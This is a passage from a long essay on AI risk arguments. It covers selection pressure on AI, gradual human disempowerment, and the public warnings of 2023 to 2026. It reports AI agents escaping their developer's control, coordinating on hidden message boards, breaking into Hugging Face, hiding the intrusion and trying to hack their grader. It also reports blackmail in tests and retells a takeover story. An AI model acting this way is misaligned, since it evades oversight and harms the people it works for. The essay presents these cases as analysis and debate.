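Dogs also meet Lewontin's three conditions, yet many breeds are meek because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* uses this example to argue that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. In their view, he shows that AI will undergo selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, but then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, where no intelligent breeder chooses.

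For them, the key factor is who controls reproduction. People decide which AI models to develop and release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself in the wild. In the numerical example, if courts and customers punished companies for what loose agents do, and companies therefore copied those agents 10 per cent less often instead of more often, the loose agents would almost disappear within the same 48 generations.

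Hendrycks replies to this objection in an appendix, arguing that the people who choose are themselves under pressure. If a manager picks the most competitive agent because her company would otherwise fail, competition is driving her choice, so he sees little point in calling it artificial. That is sometimes true, but competition doesn't always reward danger. Airlines compete fiercely, and Hendrycks himself reports that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in twenty years under strict regulation. However, the harm an agent does can be harder to notice than a plane crash. An agent that quietly cheats a supplier, for example, may please its owner for years.

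Boudry and Friederich also consider machines that hide their selfishness from the people selecting them. They point out that only an already selfish machine would do this, so the hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. This answers the worry about scheming machines, but not a simpler problem that Hendrycks raises. If people reward answers that seem right to them, they may end up with machines that tell them what they want to hear, even if those machines have no motives to hide.

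The two philosophers don't claim that domesticated AI is safe. An army could breed lethal systems, as people have bred fighting dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI would be gravely dangerous if it "went feral", copying itself without supervision and competing for money and computing time.

Biologists and AI researchers argued in 2026 about how close the danger from evolving AI is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned of it in April, in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*. They want human control over AI's reproduction to be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry answered in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the danger is further off than they suggest. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective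 measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible.

The principle is a good reason to take easy precautions now, but it doesn't help a regulator decide when to take burdensome ones. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) say that regulators need a repeatable way to decide when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing safety checks.

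### What happens when people stop being useful

Perfectly obedient machines can still take people's jobs, and if enough of them do, people may lose their influence over society. Domestication is a good answer to the fear of selfish machines, but it does not prevent this. Jan Kulveit summarises the argument in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. Civilisation serves people mostly because they are useful to it, so we should expect it to serve them less when human thinking stops being useful.

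*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and five colleagues, applies this to the economy, culture and the state. People influence all three on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also do so without trying, because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to keep people alive, skilled and reasonably willing. The paper argues that this second kind of influence matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

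Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the United States economy, and for over a century about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour. The economy is therefore mostly people making things for other people. You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and you have the money because somebody wants your work too. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages will no longer give most people a share of what the economy produces.

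Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. AI might be able to do the new tasks too. Companies would also hand over decisions about investment and suppliers to AI, because a company that waits for a human to approve each one may lose business to a faster rival. As people come to expect AI to do this work, they will have less reason to spend years learning a profession, which will leave employers with fewer skilled people and more need of AI.

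The argument about culture is similar. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to carry them, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, praises this point and argues that culture has had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, but will no longer have to once AI makes human labour obsolete. If machines write, recommend and even read most of what circulates, an ideology could thrive without healthy human followers.

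Kulveit and his colleagues offer a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes turned into a moody, occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and the posts entered the training data of later models. Some of those models, including ones from other companies, will now play Sydney after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm, and it is weak evidence for a claim about all of culture. People shared the conversations because they found them funny or alarming, so human taste still determined much of what spread.

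### A state that needs neither taxpayers nor soldiers

The argument is clearest for governments. In a hypothetical democracy of ten million people, the government collects £100 billion a year, mostly from taxes on wages. Over twenty years, automated firms take over most of the economy and the government's revenue doubles.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from wages | £80 billion | £10 billion |
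| Revenue from firms' profits | £20 billion | £190 billion |
| Loss if a tenth of workers strike or emigrate | £8 billion (8%) | £1 billion (0.5%) |
| Loss if a tenth of firms' profits move abroad | £2 billion (2%) | £19 billion (9.5%) |

At first the government loses four times as much by angering workers as by angering firms, not counting the jobs that firms would take with them. Twenty years later it loses nineteen times as much by angering firms as by angering workers. Schools used to pay for themselves because educated workers earned more and paid more tax, but now they are only an expense.

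The army once had 100,000 soldiers, and a minister who ordered them to fire on a crowd had to worry that they would refuse or turn on the government. Now a few hundred technicians look after the drones, and police software predicts most protests before they start. Members of parliament ask an AI system to draft laws and then to explain what they mean. The officials who used to bend cruel rules for people in trouble have retired.

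Nobody has cancelled an election or broken the constitution, and people live well. The government pays each of them £10,000 a year, which takes half its revenue. But the people, who once funded the government, now depend on it for money. If it cut the payment to £5,000, they could vote it out, but they could no longer put much pressure on it by striking, leaving or refusing to serve.

Competition between countries makes even the payment to citizens insecure. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* describes two AI-run states, one devoted to pleasing its humans and the other to acquiring resources. The second grows stronger and might take over the first. In the worked example, a neighbour that paid its citizens nothing would have £100 billion more to invest every year.

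This is easy to overstate. Rich countries spend a great deal on pensioners, most of whom do no paid work, and their rivals have not overrun them. But pensioners vote, they have children who work, and most workers expect to become pensioners. The payment in the example would also have voters behind it, but few of them would be workers the state needed.

Some evidence comes from research, cited by Kulveit and colleagues, on "rentier states" that live on oil. Their governments can do without taxing their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Norway is an exception, since it was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall. But Norway still taxes wages and needs people to staff its offices and armed forces, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state can do without its citizens' taxes and labour.

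### Why one system may not rescue another

Kulveit and his colleagues argue that influence between systems such as business, government and the press can do harm as easily as good, so voters and a free press may not be enough to restrain firms and governments. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to sway both politicians and public attitudes. As firms and governments come to need people less, they will have more reason to use their influence over the rest of society to speed that change.

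Some remedies also shift the problem elsewhere. If a state pays everyone a dividend to make up for lost wages, it gains power over the people who live on the payments. A state that protects its citizens from manipulative AI media gains a say in what they may hear about it. These examples show that remedies can backfire, but do not establish that they usually will. Many democracies have had pensions and broadcasting rules for decades and remained democracies.

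### Owners, voters and loyal machines

People would still own the firms, hold the votes, and have the law on their side. But Sienicki and Sienicki observe that formal authority can persist while effective influence disappears. Kulveit and his colleagues point to England's landed aristocrats, who owned a great deal at the start of the Industrial Revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

However, the aristocrats lost to other people. If a few hundred shareholders owned the automated firms and really directed them, most of humanity would be powerless, but humans would still decide what happens on Earth. Chin and colleagues point out that control is always relative to somebody, so one group can keep control after another has lost it. Rule by a few owners would be terrible for everyone else, but it would become replacement only if the owners also stopped making the decisions. They might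 stop because the systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for them to follow, and an owner who insisted on understanding every decision would fall behind one who didn't.

Aligned AI could help people defend themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* recommends AI delegates that would faithfully represent people's interests and keep up with the pace of change. But an AI that is perfectly aligned with a firm can still lay off the firm's workers or lobby against a tax. Even if every system does what its owner asks, society can drift toward an outcome that few of its members want. A delegate could warn citizens of this and help them organise, which might matter a great deal while the government still needed them, but it could not restore that need once it was gone.

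Some people would give up control on purpose. Teslo found that many in San Francisco see "handover", in which humanity entrusts its future to a benevolent AI, as one of the better outcomes. She quotes Scott Alexander, who would consider asking an AI that had proved fully aligned to "arrange the world as you see fit". People would at least have chosen this handover, whereas they could drift into disempowerment without deciding to.

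### Would people let it happen?

The worked example assumes that ten million people see their power shrink for twenty years and do nothing effective about it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for this kind of assumption. Jedlička says that *Gradual Disempowerment* counts only the feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out feedback that might slow or reverse the process, such as political movements and open conflict.

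People also react to what they expect. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and it fails even if it was sound. Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could similarly cause an upheaval before the AI arrives. He calls this a "social singularity".

The best objection to the gradual story is that people would notice what was happening and coordinate against it. Kulveit and his colleagues reply that firms would influence politics and culture, and that governments with AI police could stop protests early. But those police arrive late in the story, and in the first years people can still withhold their labour and the state still needs human soldiers. The argument therefore depends on how fast people lose their usefulness compared with how fast they organise. Conflict would not necessarily help them, because a frightened government might replace its soldiers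 with drones sooner.

Even if a country's people did organise, it would still face competition from other countries. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human approval for important decisions and forbidding AI systems to own property, but they expect these measures to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more a rule slows growth, the more firms gain by evading it, and countries without the rule may become the most powerful.

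Hendrycks is somewhat more hopeful. He notes that cooperation against nuclear proliferation has stopped several countries from building the bomb. He also proposes a coalition of AI systems, backed by people, to oppose any system that tries to dominate the rest, though he admits that the coalition might turn on humans. The nuclear precedent shows that rivals can agree to give up a weapon, but it is less encouraging about AI, because nobody had to give up cheaper goods and faster services to go without a bomb.

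### Trying to measure the drift

If disempowerment is gradual, people could in principle watch it happening. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measuring AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. It also suggests measuring how much popular culture people still create, and using the complexity of new laws as a rough sign of whether citizens can understand them.

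Most measurements and models from 2026 are narrower. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how disempowerment shows up in real conversations with AI assistants. It predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. Such a team might win because it is efficient, even if its human members have mostly adopted the assistant's judgements. Important work would then reflect human values less and less, even though people still signed it. The paper adds that relying on advice is not in itself a problem.

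*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formula for one person who takes an AI's advice:

Disempowerment = (what the person could have achieved alone) − (what the person can now expect to achieve)

The formula measures both amounts against the goals the person had at the start. Someone who could have reached 70 on some scale without the adviser, but can expect only 50 with it, has a score of 20. A good adviser could make the score negative. The model leaves out advisers who change what a person wants. This is a large omission because someone whose goals have shifted may not feel any loss.

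These works concern individuals, and a person can rely heavily on a chatbot in a country whose government still needs its citizens, or rarely use one in a country whose government does not. For military AI, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that researchers still need a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment, and warns that people might not detect the loss until they have ceded authority. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish how much influence people have today from the chance that they will lose it for good. A country could therefore score well on every measure of present influence while dismantling the things that protect that influence.

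### How this changes the four steps

To replace people through competition, machines have to be better value than people at most of the work that institutions depend on. That requires less than superintelligence, and it can happen without an intelligence explosion.

The point at which the economy can run without people matters more in gradual replacement than in stories of a revolt, because people lose bargaining power as they become less needed. Any physical jobs that machines still could not do would be some of the best protection people had. A government that needs electricians, for example, has to keep them reasonably content.

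Managers and ministers hand control to machines one decision at a time, usually for a sensible reason, so no machine has to seize it. Each decision may be easy to reverse when they make it, but reversing a thousand at once would be much harder, as Butler's Erewhonians found when they gave up steam.

Divergence comes from the rewards that firms and states compete for, so it can happen without machines that seek power for their own goals. Aligning each system with its owner would therefore not be enough to prevent it, and there may be no single machine to switch off.

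The result could be comfortable, at least for a while. Kulveit and his colleagues think it could also end in extinction, because people need land and energy that machines could put to other uses. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control in a way that leads to its extinction, with the last deaths most likely between 2040 and 2050. His estimate is a personal judgement that goes well beyond the argument about lost influence. A very rich economy could feed everyone with a tiny part of its output, so extinction would require either competition so fierce that even this expense was a serious disadvantage, or damage, such as war or pollution, that nobody still had the power to stop.

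## The public warnings of 2023 to 2025

Bostrom, Russell and Ngo wrote for readers willing to think hard about machines that did not exist yet. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program anyone could talk to in ordinary language about almost anything, and a much larger public began to argue about where such programs might lead. By the following May, Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the 99-year-old former statesman Henry Kissinger were among those sounding the alarm, according to the Associated Press's *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023). Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's science office until that February, told the agency that "the chatbot moment" had started a national and international conversation that went beyond experts and developers.

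### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute followed its open letter of 2015 with a much more specific one, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The signatories call on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, for at least six months. If the laboratories won't stop, the signatories want governments to make them. Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and independent experts would check that everyone followed them.

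The signatories also ask whether we should automate all jobs, let machines flood our news with propaganda, risk losing control of our civilisation, or develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The last question is Butler's subject, but they don't argue that such minds are coming or explain how they would replace anyone. A person could sign out of concern about propaganda and think the rest far-fetched.

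The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and others, according to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that it had more than 1,100 signatures when it became public on 29 March, including those of Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Some early names were false because the letter had leaked onto social media and pranksters had added people who never signed. By 31 March the institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories. The total passed 27,000 that spring and stood at 31,810 in August 2026, so most signatories signed within a couple of months.

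The institute admitted that the rules it wanted would take longer than six months to write. It hoped that competing companies would use the pause to agree on safer ways to proceed, and it believed they would privately welcome one. Its precedent was the decision by biologists to halt some of their own experiments before they met at Asilomar in 1975. Unlike the AI companies, those biologists were not selling a product against a rival. Silicon Valley did not heed the call, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

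### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter, announced in early May 2023 that he had left Google after ten years. He had spent decades developing neural networks, work for which he shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun. He told interviewers that he wanted to talk about safety "without having to worry about how it interacts with Google's business". He also mentioned his age, 75, and said that Google had acted very responsibly.

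Fortune (2023) quotes Hinton as saying that he had "suddenly switched" his views and now thought machines were very close to being more intelligent than people. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* describes the reasons he gave at a conference that same week. He had long assumed that computer models were less powerful than brains, but GPT-4 had far fewer connections than a brain and still seemed to know a thousand times as much as any one person. Many copies of a model can also run on different computers and share what each one learns, whereas a physicist has to teach quantum mechanics to other people slowly. Turing gave much the same reason in 1951, but Hinton was talking about machines that people were already using.

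Sooner or later, Hinton said, someone will let machines set their own subgoals, and the machines will quickly find that getting more control helps with almost everything else, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. They could get that control by manipulating people, having read every novel and all of Machiavelli. Humanity, he said, might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". Butler had taken comfort from the machines' need for us, but Hinton expected that need to end. The machines might keep us for a while to run the power stations, he said, "but after that, maybe not".

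Hinton's account of what machines would want is thin, like most earlier ones. He doesn't explain how much control a machine would seek, or why people would fail to notice. His experience also qualifies him much better to judge what neural networks can learn than whether a program could persuade people to let it run a country. LeCun, who had won the same prize for related work, was far more optimistic, so readers could not settle the matter by deferring to prizewinners. Still, Hinton's change of mind made it much harder to say that people who understood AI weren't worried. Karnofsky had made that objection to the Singularity Institute in 2011.

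Hinton told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that it was as if aliens had landed and people hadn't quite realised because the aliens spoke such good English. Lambert reports in *Is AI a danger to humanity or our salvation?* that Hinton told a packed hall in Cambridge he had "decided to shout fire" without knowing which way to run. He thought it might be rational to stop developing AI, but naive to expect it while Google had to compete with Microsoft and the United States with China. His one hope was that everybody had a reason to help prevent a takeover, because everybody would lose from one. But that reason would motivate only people who believed a takeover was likely, and many of the people building AI didn't.

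### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", as it is for dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. In the preamble, the center explains that experts found it difficult to voice their worst fears about AI. It wanted to create common knowledge, so that a privately worried researcher would know that others were worried too, and that those others also knew they were not alone.

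More than 300 people had signed by the day of release, according to Complex's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Warn That Minimizing ‘Risk of Extinction From AI’*. They included Hinton, Bengio, professors from Chinese universities, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that nobody from the leadership of Meta, LeCun's employer, had signed. Horvitz also signed, fourteen years after his panel of experts had reported scepticism about any large-scale loss of control.

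The sentence does not specify how extinction would happen or how likely it is. People who expected machines to take over could sign it, and so could people who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus, which could cause extinction without machines replacing humans. The statement is therefore strong evidence that eminent researchers took extinction seriously in 2023, but much weaker evidence that they expected machines to replace us. It also included no request that companies stop doing anything, so Altman and the others could sign it and go on training models.

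### A book with no hedging

Yudkowsky had given up on moderate measures by then. In April 2022 he wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard", and that survival was unattainable. On 16 September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, put their case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list, and *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* chose it as one of the best of the year.

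In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and they add that they don't mean this as hyperbole. Their bluntness was partly strategic. According to Astral Codex Ten, other campaigners thought a cautious message would keep universities and governments listening, while MIRI thought the public was sick of cautious messages and might act on a clear one.

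*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out the argument. Engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing it line by line, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it will do. A system trained to succeed also comes to behave as if it wants things. The chess program Stockfish feels nothing, but it guards its queen because doing so wins games. A system's wants may also be far from what its training rewarded. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for surviving and having children, and we ended up craving ice cream. A superintelligence with similarly unforeseen wants would have little reason to keep people around, and people fighting it would be as outmatched as a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army.

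Three chapters of the book follow an AI called Sable as it steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic, makes itself far more intelligent, and finally covers the Earth with power plants and launches probes into space. The story includes both extinction and replacement, and the book covers all four steps. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty to monitor most of the world's advanced AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. According to Collier's *More Was Possible*, nobody could own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. In that year, companies were using tens of thousands of chips to train a single model.

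Kraus finds the case worth taking seriously but unproven. Kraus argues that evolution had no engineer who could stop it partway to run tests and make changes, whereas AI companies have thousands, and that cheap AI systems could read a stronger system's memory and messages for signs of plotting. Kraus also finds the story implausible because Sable's makers do no real safety testing on a system that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Kraus is right on that point, since Anthropic was already testing its models in 2025 and publishing alarming results, such as the blackmail of the fictional executive.

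Collier's criticism is more damaging, since she shares much of the authors' worry. They insist that humanity will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. She replies that this follows only if AI jumps suddenly from harmless to unstoppable, a claim the book hardly defends, because otherwise researchers can learn from each model before they build the next. She also points out that Yudkowsky was equally sure of the same conclusions by 2008, when he imagined AI that people would program by hand, so those conclusions can't depend on AI being "grown".

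Yudkowsky told Collier that his argument does not need a sudden jump in capability. He has a point, because even gradual progress must at some stage produce the first system that could defeat us, and no earlier system will have had the choice of whether to do so. He and Nate Soares compare relying on tests of earlier systems to expecting a spacecraft to work near Mars because it worked on Earth. But if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, tests on the last one are much better evidence than that comparison suggests, so their argument does not show that everyone will certainly die.

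Reviewers also brought up Yudkowsky's past predictions. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalls that he once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer fairly adds that a person can be overconfident and a serial doom-monger and still be right. Yudkowsky had told a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist had a 99.5 per cent chance of dying because of AI. His argument didn't need a figure nearly that high, since most people would refuse to board a plane with a 5 per cent chance of crashing, and a government could reasonably apply the same caution to superintelligence.

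### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, five weeks after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute released another short statement, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done "safely and controllably", and strong public support. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 initial signatories. Newsletters from the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety reported over 15,000 by that evening and over 50,000 in November. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute's count was 134,015, more than four times that of the pause letter.

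The signatories were an unusual mixture. The institute's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell along with Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama. It also lists an adviser to the Pope, two evangelical leaders, a retired head of the American armed forces, Prince Harry, and Frank Wilczek, who had written the 2014 warning with Hawking. It doesn't list Altman, Hassabis or Amodei. They had been willing to say that reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority, but signing this time would have meant asking governments to ban something their companies were trying to build.

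Russell said the statement only demanded adequate safety measures and was not a ban in the usual sense. It puts the burden of proof on developers, which the pause letter would have done for only six months, and unlike Joy's relinquishment, it leaves people free to develop AI for medicine or energy. But it is vague about where the prohibition begins. The pause letter set its limit at GPT-4, a definite model, and inspectors could at least compare the computing power used to train later ones. Superintelligence is defined by what it can do, which developers may learn only after training it. A workable law would need a limit well short of superintelligence, and signatories as different as Bannon and Rice might not agree on where to put it.

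### What had changed since 2000 and 2014

Joy's readers in 2000 had to imagine intelligent robots, and most of the people who heard Hawking's warning in 2014 had never used a machine that could hold a conversation. In 2023 people could try one for free. Selman had said that researchers became more concerned when machines began to see and hear, and ChatGPT seems to have had a similar effect on the public. It made the capability step much easier to believe but was less informative about the other three steps, since a polite program that helps with homework gives little sense of what a more capable one would do with power.

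The people giving the warnings had changed too. Joy wrote software and Hawking studied black holes, so AI researchers could dismiss both as outsiders. Some experts signed the open letter of 2015, but it mentioned only "pitfalls". In 2023, some of the most respected researchers in the field and the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement that used the word "extinction".

The texts differ in whether they speak of replacement, extinction or both.

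| Text | Speaks of being replaced? | Speaks of extinction? | Asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (March 2023) | Yes | No | A pause of at least six months |
| Extinction statement (May 2023) | No | Yes | Priority for reducing the risk |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's book (September 2025) | Yes, in the story of Sable | Yes | A treaty to stop the research |
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Only in supporters' remarks | Only in the announcement and supporters' remarks | A ban until it is safe and the public agrees |

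Prince Harry, one of the supporters, said that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it". Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, objects to AI "designed to replace people", which could mean replacing them as workers or as a species. The claim that machines will take over decisions from living people got much less attention than the claim that they will kill everyone, although the claim about decisions needs less proof. Readers who decided, as Vermeer's team had reason to, that AI was unlikely to kill every human may have concluded that there was nothing to worry about.

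### What governments did

*Big bang, low bar* recounts how the subject reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament within months. In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked during the war. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test new models. President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, but President Trump cancelled that order in January 2025. The European Union passed a broad law on AI in 2024, but it had started drafting the law before ChatGPT existed, so the warnings don't fully explain it.

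No government imposed a pause, and by the end of 2025 none had prohibited superintelligence. In *The human era is ending*, the philosopher John Gray (2023) had said there was "no chance of any pause" because companies and countries are competing. He thinks humanity can't take control of AI because humanity consists of billions of people who want different things and is not an agent. He places the pause letter and Hinton in the same tradition as Butler and Good.

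Gray was right about the pause, but his reason would also rule out every arms treaty, and countries with conflicting aims have signed several. In these years, governments accepted the proposals that burdened companies least, such as meetings and tests, and balked at those that meant giving up a product.

### Does the talk distract from present harms?

Many researchers thought the warnings were doing damage. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that people should focus on the real harm AI was already causing over "end-of-humanity hype". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which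 studies AI's effects on society, told the Associated Press that today's harms fall unevenly and make existing inequalities worse. For example, companies that screen job applicants with a biased program hurt people now, and fewer famous scientists speak for those people.

A related suspicion is that the warnings benefit the companies. According to an essay in Undark, "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork" partly because executives give up far less by warning of a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm their products already do. Talk of machines that could end the world may also impress investors, and rules that only large companies can afford to follow would burden their smaller rivals most.

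This is a good reason to distrust executives who sign a sentence and change nothing. It doesn't explain the warnings from Hinton, who left his job before he spoke, or from Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to shut down the companies' main line of research. A motive for making a claim also doesn't make the claim false. The objection about distraction doesn't settle whether the warnings are true either, since a real danger could still draw attention away from a more urgent one. The Future of Life Institute answered that the two concerns "are not mutually exclusive", and Hendrycks too wanted governments to deal with both. But this doesn't show that people do worry about both.

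Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

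People who had read about existential threats rated AI's ability to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently become less worried about immediate harms. In the first experiment they became slightly more worried about them. In the second they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of comparisons. The drop did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

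This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't push other worries out of a reader's mind. But the participants answered after a single reading, so the experiments didn't measure the effect of years of such headlines. The participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly without having to choose between them. The critics are at least as concerned about people who do have to choose, such as an editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget. If a parliament has a single afternoon for AI and spends it on extinction, it will put off dealing with biased hiring software, even if voters are still worried about it.

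## September 2026: the warnings reach a mass audience

The warnings of 2023 to 2025 were mostly about what AI might do one day. In late July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped its control during a test and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers store and share code. By the end of September two members of Congress had drafted a ban on superintelligence, the heads of rival companies had agreed that AI should advance more slowly, and President Trump had told the United Nations that the people predicting disaster were wrong.

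### The summer's incidents

Other companies soon made similar admissions. Anthropic reported four intrusions by its agents, and Meta reported one. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, compares the summer to finding a cockroach in your flat, because one usually means that there are more. In late August OpenAI gave more details about the Hugging Face case, and METR, which it had brought in to investigate, produced a 91-page report. About 1,200 agents had taken part. They had set up hidden message boards, planned the intrusion there and tried to cover it up afterwards, but left tens of thousands of messages behind.

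Cotra, who worked on the investigation, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her figure is hard to interpret because nobody knows how difficult the rest of the way is. To take over, a swarm would have to keep running while its makers tried to switch it off, and the agents hadn't shown they could do that. Futrelle says they were persistent and well coordinated but not superhumanly intelligent.

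The incident is better evidence about divergence than the 2025 blackmail tests, in which researchers had made blackmail the obvious move. This time the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to break into the program that graded their work, which suggests they were seeking a high score rather than power for its own sake.

### Coxon resigns and Hubinger agrees

On 3 September Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called for a ban on superintelligence. Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026) report in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* that the call followed a string of AI-powered cyberattacks. Sanders said there was a frightening new story nearly every day about companies losing control of their technology. Casar said cutting-edge AI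 was "less regulated than the average food truck".

Five days later, on Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

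The Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) says that the researcher's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports over 115 million views by the next evening. The first figure probably also counts views, and the number of readers must have been smaller because one person can see a post several times.

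Coxon gave an employee's view of Dung's premise about incentives. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he argued that researchers see the dangers but carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He thought private companies should not make such a decision alone. He did not accuse his colleagues of faking their safety work. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would make companies cut corners. He added that people sometimes seemed too paranoid about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pushing ahead.

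All of this was testimony about what people inside the companies believe, not new evidence that AI would kill anyone. Other employees could confirm or deny it, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed it within hours. Stanciuc dates his reply to the following day, but her article appeared at half past midnight California time, so he can't have replied much later than that.

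"Jacob is correct here," Hubinger wrote. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem. Stanciuc's paraphrase, that Anthropic is not on a path to a plan at all, is a little stronger than what Hubinger wrote.

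Hubinger's estimate also covers a longer period than Coxon's, running ten years to 2036 rather than about four years to the end of the decade. It is a personal judgement, and there are no past cases from which to calculate such a probability. It also concerns extinction, which Vermeer's team at RAND thought would be immensely hard to bring about.

Still, if the engineer in charge of a dam's safety said the dam had a 10 per cent chance of bursting, the people living below it would want to know, even if he couldn't show his calculations.

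### Nine hours on a Saturday

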